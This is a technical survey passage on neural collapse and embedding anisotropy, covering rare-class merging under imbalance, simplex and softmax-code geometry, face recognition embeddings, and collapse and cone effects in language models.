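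Because the condition depends on the total N, adding examples of frequent classes can make rare classes merge. Fang and colleagues observed a related effect on accuracy. They kept five or six images in each rare class and increased the size of the frequent classes from equal to a thousand times larger. Test accuracy on the rare classes fell, in some cases below 10%. However, many of the errors were images from rare classes assigned to frequent ones, which can happen without merging.

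### Unequal lengths and angles

Below the threshold, the rare classes stay distinct but the frame is asymmetric. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) derived its shape in the limit as the penalties approach zero. They minimize ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖² while requiring each example's correct-class score to exceed its other scores by at least 1.

The solution comes from the centred label matrix Ẑ, which has a row for each class and a column for each example. An entry is 1 − 1/K if the example belongs to the class and −1/K if it doesn't. For two class sizes, Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that the optimal scores equal Ẑ exactly, whatever the imbalance. If Ẑ = V Λ Uᵀ is its singular value decomposition, then

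W Wᵀ = V Λ Vᵀ,  Hᵀ H = U Λ Uᵀ.

These products contain all the lengths and angles. The researchers call the result simplex-encoded-labels interpolation, or SELI.

Take their example of two large classes with 50 examples each and two small ones with 5 each. Ẑ has three singular values:

- √50 = 7.07, for the direction that separates the two large classes
- √27.5 = 5.24, for the direction that separates large classes from small ones
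- √5 = 2.24, for the direction that separates the two small classes

The squared length of the vector is 7.07/2 + 5.24/4 = 4.85 for a large class and 2.24/2 + 5.24/4 = 2.43 for a small class. Replacing the singular values in these sums with their reciprocals gives the squared lengths of the class means, which are 0.118 for a large class and 0.271 for a small class.

| | Class vectors | Class means | Simplex frame |
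|---|---|---|---|
| Length, large ÷ small | 1.41 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Two large classes | −0.46 (117°) | −0.19 (101°) | −0.33 (109°) |
| Large and small | −0.38 (112°) | −0.27 (105°) | −0.33 (109°) |
| Two small classes | 0.08 (85°) | −0.65 (130°) | −0.33 (109°) |

Imbalance affects the class vectors and the class means in opposite ways. Small classes have short class vectors that lie close together, but long class means that lie far apart. The penalty on a class vector of a given length is the same however many examples use it, so lengthening the vectors of large classes helps most. The penalty on features is added for every example, so long features add little to the total penalty for a class with only five examples.

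In the limit of vanishing penalties, the vectors of rare classes approach each other slowly as the imbalance ratio grows. With ten classes, half of them rare, the formula of Thrampoulidis and colleagues gives a cosine between these vectors of 0.34 at a ratio of 100 and 0.87 at 10,000. They therefore merge at a finite ratio only if the penalties do not vanish.

Hong and Ling prove that the scores approach a simplex frame as the training set grows at a fixed ratio, with a penalty that weakens in proportion to 1/N. This agrees with SELI, since the columns of Ẑ also form a simplex frame. Hong and Ling also state that the class vectors and class means approach a simplex frame, which seems to contradict the unequal lengths and angles above. But their own formula derives W from the scores weighted by class size, and for simplex scores it gives those same unequal lengths and angles.

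With ReLU features, the class means stay at right angles, as in the balanced case, but Dang and colleagues prove that the lengths of the means depend on class size. For five classes of 5,000 examples and five of 500, again with the penalties of Zhu and colleagues, Dang's formulas give means 1.4 times as long for the rare classes as for the frequent ones. The correct class's score exceeds the next highest by 2.7 for rare classes and 4.2 for frequent ones. As a class shrinks further, its mean eventually gets shorter, reaching zero at a threshold K/(K − 1) times that of Hong and Ling.

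The evidence that trained networks approach the predicted geometry is better for class vectors than for features. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with class-size ratios up to 100. The networks came closer to SELI than to a simplex frame, but they converged more slowly at high ratios, and their class means converged less well than their class vectors. Dang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 to 5,000 images per class, a mild imbalance, and found that all three approached the geometry their theory predicts.

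### Effects on both kinds of anisotropy

In the four-class example, the measures from the first section depend on which examples are sampled. The averages here include pairs from the same class.

| Set of vectors | Average cosine | Top-direction share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, balanced training | 0 | 33% | 3.00 |
| Features, 50/50/5/5 training, same mix | 0.29 | 64% | 2.10 |
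| Features, 50/50/5/5 training, equal mix | 0.01 | 57% | 2.37 |
| Class vectors, 50/50/5/5 training | 0.01 | 49% | 2.57 |

Imbalance concentrates the variance in every case, but for different reasons. The large classes dominate the variance of the class vectors because their vectors are longer. They dominate the variance of the training features because they have more examples, even though their means are shorter. The long means of the small classes make this variance more even than in a perfect simplex frame with the same class sizes, which would have a participation ratio of only 1.58. In a sample with equal numbers from each class, the variance is greatest along the direction that separates the two small classes.

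The shared offset also depends on the class sizes in the sample. The four class means sum to zero, but the average over the training set is shifted towards the larger classes. When ReLU features from different classes are at right angles, the average cosine is the sum of the squared class shares, which is 0.42 for this training set, compared with 0.25 for four equal classes.

Merging has a stronger effect on the participation ratio. If all the rare classes share one point, K_A + 1 distinct points remain, which span at most K_A directions after centring. With three frequent and seven rare classes, the participation ratio is therefore at most 3, compared with 9 for a balanced classifier.

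### Remedies and accuracy on rare classes

Weakening the penalties may keep rare classes from merging. The critical class size is N² λ_W λ_H, so a feature penalty ten times smaller lets classes about ten times smaller stay distinct. Fang and colleagues likewise found that rare classes merged at lower imbalance ratios when weight decay was stronger, but they point out that no fixed penalty prevents this at every ratio.

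Another remedy is to repeat the rare examples or, equivalently, give them more weight in the loss. In the layer-peeled model, repeating each rare example R times restores equal angles between all class vectors. Fang and colleagues tried repetition rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on FashionMNIST with R = 1,000. The table gives test accuracy on the rare classes without repetition and at the best rate.

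| Frequent classes | VGG11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.3% → 41.1% | 30.7% → 37.9% |
| 5 | 20.3% → 57.2% | 34.3% → 53.5% |
| 7 | 17.0% → 30.5% | 5.5% → 8.1% |

These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best rate by its test accuracy. Still, the best rate was never 1,000, the only one that fully restores the symmetry in the model. Separating the vectors of the rare classes evidently helps up to a point, but copying six images a thousand times adds no new information about the class.

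A fixed simplex head imposes the symmetry directly, because its class vectors form a simplex frame before training starts and only the features change. Kothapalli describes early work by Pernici and colleagues, in which heads fixed as simplexes or other regular shapes classified images about as well as trained heads. Dang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Yang and colleagues that the optimal features line up with a fixed simplex head regardless of class sizes.

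Trained networks don't fully reach that optimum. Wang, Gao and Xie (2025), in *Space Alignment Matters*, found low cosines between class means and class vectors even in methods designed to restore the simplex. They also analyze the case where both sets form perfect simplex frames but one is rotated by an angle α from the other. For small noise of size σ, the error rate behaves like exp(−β/σ²), and the rotation multiplies the best possible β by at most cos² α. At 45°, β is at most half its best value. On CIFAR-100, adding a loss term that rewarded alignment raised a ResNet-32's accuracy, and reversing the term's sign lowered the accuracy. They also report consistent gains from adding alignment to existing methods on long-tailed benchmarks, where class sizes decrease gradually from many examples to a few.

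Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BCE3S*, also consider fixed heads to be poorly aligned with the features, and prefer to learn evenly spread class vectors. They replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, so that large and small class vectors no longer affect each other through a shared denominator. Two further terms pull features of the same class together and push class vectors apart. The method reached 59.5% accuracy on the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the best result in their comparison. This is weak evidence that symmetry itself helps the rare classes, because the method changes three things at once and the accuracy is measured over all classes.

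*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (Hwang, Hur and Kim, 2026) argues that rare classes should not collapse completely. In its model, spread within a class brings test examples closer to the decision boundary, but it also reduces the error from estimating the class with few examples. Below a certain class size, some spread gives a lower error rate than none, and under a further condition the best spread increases as classes get smaller. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that spread reduces estimation error, which the paper takes from research on transfer learning and does not derive.

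Hwang and colleagues keep the simplex as a fixed head but let each input switch off some feature dimensions. They also require a larger margin for rare classes, proportional to n_k^(−1/4), where n_k is the number of training images in class k. On the long-tailed version of ImageNet, where classes have between 5 and 1,280 images, the smallest class needs four times the margin of the largest. They report the best overall accuracy on four benchmarks, and within-class spread that increases from frequent to rare classes. On one of the four, iNaturalist-2018, they trained the head instead, because a simplex for its 8,142 classes does not fit in their network's 2,048 feature dimensions. A fixed simplex therefore cannot explain the gain on that benchmark.

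## More classes than feature dimensions

A simplex for 8,142 classes doesn't fit in 2,048 dimensions because K vectors in a simplex frame span K − 1 dimensions. The matrix of their dot products is a multiple of I − 11ᵀ/K, which has rank K − 1, but the dot-product matrix of d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d. A simplex frame therefore requires K ≤ d + 1. Many networks have more classes than this, including language models and face recognition systems, which treat each person as a class.

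### Spreading over a sphere

Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, studied a free-features problem in which every vector has length 1. In its symmetric version, a single vector u_i serves as both the feature and the class vector of class i, and the loss is

Σ_i log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(α(u_i · u_j − 1))),

where α is the inverse of the temperature. If K is at most d + 1, the minimum is a simplex frame for every α. As K grows with d fixed, the minimizing points approach a uniform distribution on the sphere. That distribution has a mean of zero and equal variance in all directions, so it is isotropic in both senses.

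Lu and Steinerberger don't determine the arrangement for a finite K above d + 1, but their expansion for small α shows what the loss penalizes. Apart from constants, and once the vectors sum to nearly zero, it is approximately

(α/K) ‖Σ_i u_i‖² + (α²/2K) Σ_{i,j} (u_i · u_j)².

The first term penalizes the shared offset. When the offset is zero, the double sum in the second term equals K² divided by the participation ratio, so the second term penalizes variance concentration and is smallest when the participation ratio is d. At high temperatures, cross-entropy on a sphere therefore penalizes anisotropy in both senses, but it penalizes the offset more strongly than variance concentration.

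### Softmax codes

In practice the temperature is usually low, often well below 0.1. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) analyze the limit as the temperature tends to zero. They use a normalized head, free features of length 1 and classes of equal size.

Suppose an example's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other class by δ. At a low temperature τ, the example's loss is roughly exp(−δ/τ). As τ shrinks, the examples with the smallest δ come to dominate the average loss, so minimizing that average becomes equivalent to making the smallest δ as large as possible.

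For fixed class vectors, the best feature for class k depends on the convex hull of the other class vectors, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. The feature should point from the nearest point of this hull towards w_k, and the lead it achieves is the distance between the two. The class vectors should therefore solve

maximize min_k dist(w_k, hull of all w_j with j ≠ k).

Jiang and colleagues call a solution a softmax code. For four classes in the plane, the best arrangement is a square, with a distance of 1. If the vectors instead form a rectangle whose short sides join vectors 60° apart, the distance falls to 0.87.

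They prove that the class vectors form a softmax code at every optimum of the limiting problem, for any K and d. The other parts of collapse need further conditions. The features of a class provably coincide unless the class is a "rattler", meaning that its distance to the hull is greater than the smallest such distance among the classes. A rattler's features can move somewhat without affecting the smallest lead.

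Whether features align with class vectors depends on the Tammes problem of placing points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. If neither problem has rattlers, the features always equal the class vectors if and only if the two problems have the same solutions. Jiang and colleagues proved that the solutions match for d = 2 and for K ≤ d + 1, and conjectured that they match in general.

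They also proved bounds on how well the classes can be separated. In 512 dimensions, their lower bound on the best distance is about 0.48 for 10,000 classes and 0.47 for a million. The dimension needed for a given separation grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so systems can have far more classes than dimensions.

### Tests on trained networks

Jiang and colleagues trained three convolutional architectures with ten feature dimensions on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They also trained the architectures with 512 dimensions on 500,000 face images of 10,000 people. Over 200 epochs, the features of each class contracted, the class vectors aligned with the class means, and the smallest distance to the hull moved towards the best value numerical optimization could find. This required a low temperature (0.1 for the object images and 0.02 for the faces).

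Normalization also affects how the class means are arranged. When a ResNet-18 with two feature dimensions was trained on 30 classes of CIFAR-100, using weight decay instead of normalized vectors, the class means had unequal lengths and uneven directions. The free-features model with penalties gave a similar result, so a lack of flexibility in the network was not the cause. With normalization, the 30 class means were evenly spaced around a circle.

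This result limits a broader hypothesis by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, that centred class means become equally long and spread evenly over a sphere even when K exceeds d + 1. They tested this by measuring an energy that is high when points are close together. For ten MNIST classes in two dimensions, the average energy per pair ended close to 0.917, the value for ten evenly spaced points. But the energy depends only on directions, so it cannot detect unequal lengths. It is also a weak test of class vectors in high dimensions, because random vectors there are already well spread. In a CIFAR-100 network with 64 feature dimensions, the energy of the class vectors was close to the minimum from the start.

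The classes are also no longer all equally far apart, as they are in the simplex, so it matters which classes are neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with two feature dimensions on images of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. In all five runs, the class vectors formed a square with cats next to dogs. When the researchers fixed the class vectors with cats and dogs at opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements that put cats next to dogs. Unlike a perfect simplex, a collapsed embedding with K greater than d + 1 can therefore carry some information about which classes are similar.

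### Twice as many classes as dimensions

When K = 2d, the softmax code consists of the unit vectors along the d coordinate axes and their negatives, up to rotation. In three dimensions these six points are the corners of an octahedron, and the general shape is called a cross-polytope or orthoplex. For each class, the convex hull of the other class vectors contains the origin, and the distance from the class's own vector to that hull is 1.

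Each vector has one opposite, with a cosine of −1, and is at right angles to all the others. *Beyond Minimum Distance* (2026) counts 4d(d − 1) ordered pairs at right angles and 2d opposite pairs. The cosines of the opposite pairs add up to −2d, and pairing each class with itself adds 2d. The average cosine between random examples from balanced classes is therefore exactly 0, even without centring.

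The covariance matrix is

(1/2d) Σ_i (e_i e_iᵀ + (−e_i)(−e_i)ᵀ) = (1/d) I,

where e_i is the unit vector along axis i. The variance is the same in every direction, the participation ratio is d and IsoScore is 1. A network with 512 feature dimensions and 1,024 fully collapsed classes would thus be isotropic in both senses, even though its features occupied only 1,024 points. Isotropy does not show that an embedding preserves differences within a class.

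Other objectives also lead to a cross-polytope. Liu and colleagues prove that it minimizes their energy when K = 2d. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (2023) finds the same shape in its analysis of training with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

### Between d + 2 and 2d classes

In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) proved that, for K between d + 2 and 2d, an arrangement is a softmax code if and only if no two class vectors form an acute angle. These arrangements also solve the Tammes problem, which confirms the conjecture of Jiang and colleagues in this range.

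The proof relies on Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 or more points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. If the two hulls share the origin, then for each class vector the hull of the others contains the origin, so its distance to that hull is at most 1. If they overlap only elsewhere, some class vector is less than 1 away from the overlap. An acute angle between two vectors also reduces the distance below 1, because the line from the origin to one of them passes closer to the other. Conversely, if no angle is acute, all the other vectors lie on or beyond the plane through the origin perpendicular to w_k, and the distance is 1.

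Alcala and colleagues also showed that these codes have no rattlers. Every feature therefore equals its class vector in the zero-temperature limit, so NC1 and NC3 hold exactly.

Several different codes tie in this limit. To separate them, Alcala and colleagues compared their cross-entropy at positive temperatures, with the features equal to the class vectors. The best codes always consist of K − d simplexes at right angles to one another, which together span the whole space. With six classes in four dimensions, there are two options:

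- a tetrahedron and a pair of opposite points
- two triangles

The tetrahedron and pair give a lower loss than the two triangles at a temperature of 0.1, but a higher loss at a temperature of 1. At low temperatures, the classes at right angles to the correct class contribute most to the loss, and there are fewer of them on average with the tetrahedron and pair (2.67 compared with 3). At high temperatures, the even variance of the triangles matters more (their participation ratio is 4, compared with 3.86 for the tetrahedron and pair), in agreement with Lu and Steinerberger's expansion.

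Neither choice causes much anisotropy. Each simplex sums to zero, so there is no shared offset. A simplex that spans m dimensions has a variance of (1 + 1/m)/K in each of them. No direction therefore has more than twice the variance of another, so the participation ratio is at least 8/9 of d.

These comparisons cover only softmax codes, so some other arrangement could have a lower loss at a positive temperature. For more than 2d classes, the codes are generally unknown outside the plane, and no one has proved that they always match the solutions to the Tammes problem.

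### How concentration fades as classes are added

The table gives the participation ratio of fully collapsed, balanced features in 512 dimensions. The two rows for 768 classes are for the evenly divided code, which performs better at high temperatures, and the lopsided code, which performs better at low temperatures.

| Classes K | Arrangement | Participation ratio | Share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
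| 10 | simplex | 9 | 1.8% |
| 100 | simplex | 99 | 19.3% |
| 513 | simplex | 512 | 100% |
| 768 | 256 triangles | 512 | 100% |
| 768 | simplex of 258 points and 255 opposite pairs | 461 | 90.1% |
| 1,024 | axes and their negatives | 512 | 100% |
| K → ∞ | uniform on the sphere | 512 | 100% |

Up to d + 1 classes, each extra class adds a direction and the concentration decreases. Beyond that, the ideal arrangement stays close to isotropic in the cases mathematicians have worked out. But this is the arrangement that minimises the loss when features can go anywhere, and face recognition tests whether real features are arranged the same way.

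### Face recognition

Face recognition systems learn to classify a fixed set of people, then discard the classification head and compare new faces by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. *ArcFace* (2018) introduced a widely used loss for this training. The loss normalizes features and class vectors, and adds a margin of 0.5 radians to the angle between each feature and its own class vector, which pushes the network to make that angle smaller. The networks have 512 feature dimensions, and the training sets contain between about 9,000 and 94,000 people.

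These networks remain far from full collapse. After training on images of about 10,000 people, the average angle between a training image's feature and the centre of its class was 38°. Each centre was on average 66° from the nearest other centre. With 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, that distance would be about 80°, so the trained centres were less evenly spread than random ones.

Class averages were also unevenly spread in a measurement with many more classes. Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities*, used a ResNet-100 trained with the ArcFace loss to compute the average embedding of each of 360,232 people. There were about 700 times as many people as dimensions, but 269 of the 512 directions held 95% of the variance, whereas a uniform spread would need 487. The effective rank was 238. If this is the usual entropy-based measure,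 the participation ratio is at most 238.

Scatter within each class cannot explain this shortfall, because Ji and colleagues measured class averages. The variance is still far less concentrated than in a ten-class network, so having many classes evidently reduces the concentration without making a network use every direction equally. One plausible reason is that real features cannot be arranged freely. Faces resemble one another in systematic ways, and a network that has to recognize new people benefits from preserving those similarities.

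Face encoders also differ from one another. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023) projected embeddings onto their leading directions of variance and generated faces from the results. FaceNet embeddings needed as few as 64 directions to preserve the perceived identity, while AdaFace embeddings needed all 512. A direction with little variance can still help tell people apart, so this test measures which directions a face generator needs, not how much variance they hold.

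## Language models as next-token classifiers

Face recognition has more classes than feature dimensions, but its classes are well defined and each image belongs to exactly one. A language model also has more classes than feature dimensions, and it lacks the other conditions under which neural collapse normally appears. It computes a feature h from the text so far and gives token k the score w_k · h, usually without a bias. The correct class is the next token, so the features of the class "dog" are those of all the contexts that "dog" follows. These differ from the vectors the model computes when it reads "dog".

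Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, ran the first systematic test of neural collapse in this setting. They trained on TinyStories, a collection of 2.1 million short children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Even this simple text is far from a balanced image dataset:

- It contains 29,233 different tokens, while the widest models had 1,024 feature dimensions.
- A token has about 16,000 training examples on average, but the standard deviation is over 32,000.
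- Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in only about three quarters of those.
- The models made one, three or ten passes over the data, compared with 350 for most of the image classifiers of Papyan and colleagues.

### Why ambiguity keeps classes from collapsing

Ambiguity matters most for collapse, because it rules out zero training error and means that even a perfect model may need to keep features of the same class apart. Suppose a language has two tokens, a and b, and two equally common kinds of context. The next token is a 90% of the time in the first kind and b 90% of the time in the second. A perfect model needs a score difference of log 9 ≈ 2.2, in favour of a for the first kind and b for the second, so the features sit at two points.

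The contexts that token *a* follows are 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Each kind of context has collapsed completely to a single point, but class *a* is spread over both points, and so is class *b*. If the likelier token has probability *q*, the within-class share of the variance is 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 36% for *q* = 0.9 and 84% for *q* = 0.7.

The proof of NC1 in the free-features model still works for this language if we group contexts by their next-token probabilities. The proof relies on all contexts in a group having the same average loss as a function of their features, which is generally not true if we group them by the token that follows.

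Abrahao proves a lower limit on the scatter for a pair of tokens. Let q(h) be the model's probability of a, given that the next token is a or b, and let q̄ be its average. Let I be the information (in nats) that the context gives the model about which of the two comes next. The proof has three steps. If I is positive, q(h) has to vary between contexts, with a variance of at least q̄(1 − q̄)I. The function that turns a score difference into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so the variance of the score difference is at least 16 times as large. And if the two class vectors differ by a vector no longer than R, the score difference can vary only if the features do. The scatter D of the features around their mean therefore satisfies

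D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

In the example with q = 0.9, I is 0.37 nats, so the score difference must have a variance of at least 1.5, and its actual variance is 4.8. Abrahao checked 286 token pairs in four trained models, and the median variance was 21 times the limit. The limit therefore shows that these features can't fully collapse, but it accounts for little of their scatter.

### Tests on 230 small models

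Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, widths from 64 to 1,024, and 1 to 12 layers. For each token, they averaged the features of all the contexts that precede it, then centred these class means by subtracting their unweighted average.

They also tested whether collapse is associated with better predictions when model size is held constant. They trained 21 copies of a two-layer model of width 768 for one pass over the data, changing only the data order, and correlated each collapse measure with the validation loss. They then used a permutation test, randomly reassigning the losses 10,000 times, to estimate how often chance would produce a correlation as strong. The table combines both sets of results.

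| Property | As models grow | R² with loss at fixed size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low within-class variability | improves | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | improves | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between class means | gets worse | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of class means with class vectors | no clear trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
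| Similar alignment for all classes | improves with width | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Head agrees with nearest class mean | improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

The best-supported properties are the even spread and the agreement with the nearest mean, which improve with scale and correlate with lower loss at fixed size. Within-class variability and equal angles miss a cautious significance threshold for seven tests, 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007. Correlations across 21 runs can't show that collapse causes better predictions. Agreement with the nearest mean was low, at roughly 10% to 30% of validation tokens, whereas a fully collapsed classifier would reach 100%. Stronger weight decay (0.1 instead of 0.0005) brought the models closer to collapse on most measures, as it often does in image classifiers.

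Two of the trends depend on how Wu and Papyan measured them. Their measure of variability for a pair of classes divides the average within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between the class means, while the standard measure divides by the square. Doubling the length of every feature therefore cuts their measure to a quarter, even though the shape of the cloud is unchanged. If feature lengths grow as the square root of the dimension, this effect alone lowers the measure 16-fold from 64 to 1,024 dimensions. Abrahao withdrew a similar result, a 145-fold improvement with scale in the Pythia models, after the trend disappeared under the standard measure.

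A rough conversion suggests that the longest-trained of the largest models was far from collapse. Its average variability was 0.000177 and its centred class means had an average length of 107. If both numbers use the same units and the means are nearly at right angles, the within-class variance was about four times the squared distance between class means. This ratio is close to zero in a collapsed network.

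It is also doubtful that the angles become less equal as models grow. Wu and Papyan divide the standard deviation of the cosines by their mean, which fell to about 0.001 in larger models, so the ratio can rise even if the angles become no less equal. The mean is small mostly because of centring, which forces it to −0.00003 if all 29,233 class means have the same length.

### The optimizer behind the missing alignment

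Wu and Papyan don't name their optimizer, but they probably used AdamW, because they adapted a training script from Hugging Face, whose training library uses AdamW by default. AdamW can give class vectors a large shared offset. Their alignment measure centres the class means but not the class vectors, so this offset could help explain why the two did not align.

The effect could be substantial. If the class vectors have equal lengths and their mean is 0.82 times as long, as in one of the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with Adam, the average cosine between each class vector and its centred class mean can't exceed √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.57, assuming the centred means also have equal lengths. Centring the class vectors too would test this explanation without training new models.

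### Variance within and between tokens in larger models

Abrahao measured collapse in 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He ran them on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and grouped the features from a late layer by the next token. He sorted the tokens into ten categories by clustering their class means. This grouping splits the centred variance into three parts.

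In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance lay within tokens. Differences between tokens of the same category accounted for 4% to 11%, and differences between categories for 4% to 12%. GPT-2 XL was the exception, with 69% within tokens and 28% between categories. Abrahao regards it as a degenerate case because its category means nearly fall on a line. The split did not change consistently with size in any model family, and it barely changed when he included about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500.

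These networks are far from collapsed, and training longer doesn't steadily bring them closer. In the Pythia models, the share between categories jumped within the first 64 steps, peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand, and fell to about 6% over the next several thousand. It partly recovered in four of six sizes. OLMo-2-1B, another open model, showed a similar pattern over a much longer run. Its within-token share fell from 99% to 73% after about a billion training tokens, then rose again to 80%. Image classifiers, by contrast, keep compressing their classes late in training. (Experiments on synthetic languages, covered in the next section, end differently.)

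In all 14 models, frequent tokens tended to have shorter centred class means than rare ones, with rank correlations between −0.25 and −0.38. The free-features model with unequal class sizes does predict this order. But ambiguity could also cause it, since a common token follows many kinds of context, whose features partly cancel in the average.

The same problem affects Wu and Papyan's observation about words with several meanings. They list 15 such words and attribute their short class means to conflicting contexts. The class mean for "wave" has a length of 44 and the one for "well" 55, compared with an average of 107. However, those for "date" and "match" are longer than average, and some of the shortest belong to words that are probably common in children's stories.

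### Reports of a narrow cone

Collapse researchers subtract the global mean, but most studies of anisotropy in language models leave it in. Two papers from 2019 made the topic prominent. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao et al.) found that token embeddings crowd together away from the origin. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh) studied the vectors that BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 compute for words in context, and found that even the vectors for unrelated words pointed in similar directions.

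Parupudi reports that the embeddings of two random sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in GPT-2 and 0.549 in BERT. If the GPT-2 vectors have similar lengths, their mean is about 16 times as long as the typical distance from an embedding to that mean.

Parupudi averaged the token vectors of each sentence for these two models, which raises the cosine. Averaging n independent vectors keeps their mean but divides their variance by n. With ten independent tokens per sentence, a token-level cosine of 0.5 would become 0.91. Correcting for this averaging still leaves GPT-2 with a cosine of about 0.96, so averaging does not explain its cone. The choice of procedure may matter more for other models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an earlier value of about 0.99 for averaged BERT embeddings, far above Parupudi's.

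### Rare tokens

Gao and colleagues attributed the cone to rare and unused tokens. When a token never occurs, every training step moves its class vector away from the current feature h. If the features share a component, the vectors of all unused tokens move in the opposite direction and end up close together.

This account does not fully explain the mean of the class vectors, which plain SGD leaves in place but an optimizer such as Adam can shift. It also resembles minority collapse, in which rare classes merge, but centring removes a common drift and leaves merged vectors merged. Biś and colleagues' result suggests that the common mean accounts for much of the high cosine similarity, which fits a common drift better than merging.

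Skewed frequencies can also give the *features* an offset, by a simpler route. A head without biases has to use the features themselves to make common tokens likelier than rare ones. Average the log-probabilities over all contexts, and write μ for the mean feature. For any two tokens j and k,

average log p_j − average log p_k = (w_j − w_k) · μ.

If the mean feature μ were zero, every token would have the same average log-probability. A model that gives "the" a higher probability than a rare surname in most contexts must therefore have a nonzero μ, whatever optimizer trained it. The identity doesn't determine the length of μ relative to the spread of the features, so it can't explain an average cosine of 0.99 without further assumptions.

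A side calculation by Abrahao is consistent with a substantial offset. In four of his models, the class means of different tokens had nearly equal components along the mean feature, with a standard deviation of only 7% to 19% of the average. The calculation does not limit how much the class means vary in other directions.

### Oversized dimensions

In many language models, a few coordinates have values far larger than the rest. Parupudi reviews the research on these coordinates. Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) found that removing them from BERT damages the model. Puccetti and colleagues (2022) linked them to token frequency, and Sun and colleagues (2024) found individual values in the thousands in large models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that these coordinates dominate cosine similarity.

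One oversized coordinate can produce either sense of anisotropy. Suppose that 767 coordinates vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, while the last is always 50. The average cosine is then 2,500/3,267 ≈ 0.77, even though the variance is spread almost evenly across the coordinates. If the last coordinate is instead 50 for half the inputs and −50 for the other half, the average cosine is 0, but that coordinate accounts for 77% of the variance.

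GPT-2 has an average cosine of 0.996, and a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance of its sentence embeddings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine is 0.572 and the largest coordinate holds 15% of the variance. In Mistral-7B, the largest coordinate holds 3%. Standardizing or removing these dimensions changes how well cosine works as a similarity score, which a later section covers. These dimensions show where the anisotropy is located, but the cause of their large values still needs explaining.

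### Self-attention

Godey and colleagues argue that anisotropy comes from self-attention, which a transformer uses to compute each token's vector partly from a weighted average of vectors at other positions. To test the rare-token explanation, they measured models that take characters or bytes as input. All of them had high average cosines in at least one layer, and the decoder of the byte-level model ByT5 had extremely high ones. This is evidence that rare words aren't the only cause, but byte-level models still have rare classes, because ordinary English text uses fewer than half of the 256 byte values.

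Their results for speech and images are harder to explain by word frequency. In three speech models, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Two of the four vision transformers, BEiT and DEiT, also had anisotropic layers, while most convolutional networks did not. But the other two, ViT and MiT, had low cosines, so self-attention doesn't always lead to a cone.

Godey and colleagues also fed random embeddings with an added common vector into an untrained transformer block. The average cosine similarity was slightly higher among the outputs than among the inputs at every size of the added vector. Averaging in the attention layer may explain this. A position that attends equally to nine independent vectors receives their average, which has the same mean but a ninth of the variance, so an average cosine similarity of 0.1 among the inputs would become 0.5 among the averages. The block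 then adds its input back, which weakens the effect.

Trained attention is more selective than this. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses average attention patterns to predict the average vector of each of the 1,000 most common tokens at each layer. When the prediction instead uses the same attention pattern for every token, attention adds an identical vector to all of them. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors, computed after centring, then falls from 0.91 to 0.79 in GPT-2 and from 0.82 to 0.43 in Qwen3-14B. Trained attention therefore also produces differences between tokens, which an uncentred cosine can hide.

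The other part of Godey and colleagues' argument concerns training. Attention takes dot products between a query vector from one position and key vectors from others, and a softmax turns these into weights. In BERT checkpoints, the average query and the average key moved in nearly parallel or opposite directions during training, the dot products grew, and attention concentrated on fewer tokens. The researchers suggest that training favours sharp attention and that this drift is a way to produce it.

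The product of the average query and the average key adds the same constant to every score, which has no effect on the softmax, so growth in the dot products alone does not establish that drift sharpens attention. A long average query sharpens attention only through its products with the differences between keys, and these products raise the scores of the same tokens at every position. The checkpoints show that drift and sharpening occur together, but not which causes the other.

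Mamba-130M, a language model that replaces self-attention with a recurrent update, is another counterexample. *Lost in State Space* reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between its internal states. These states aren't the features that enter the head, so the comparison with transformers is loose, but evidently a network's vectors can point in nearly the same direction without attention.

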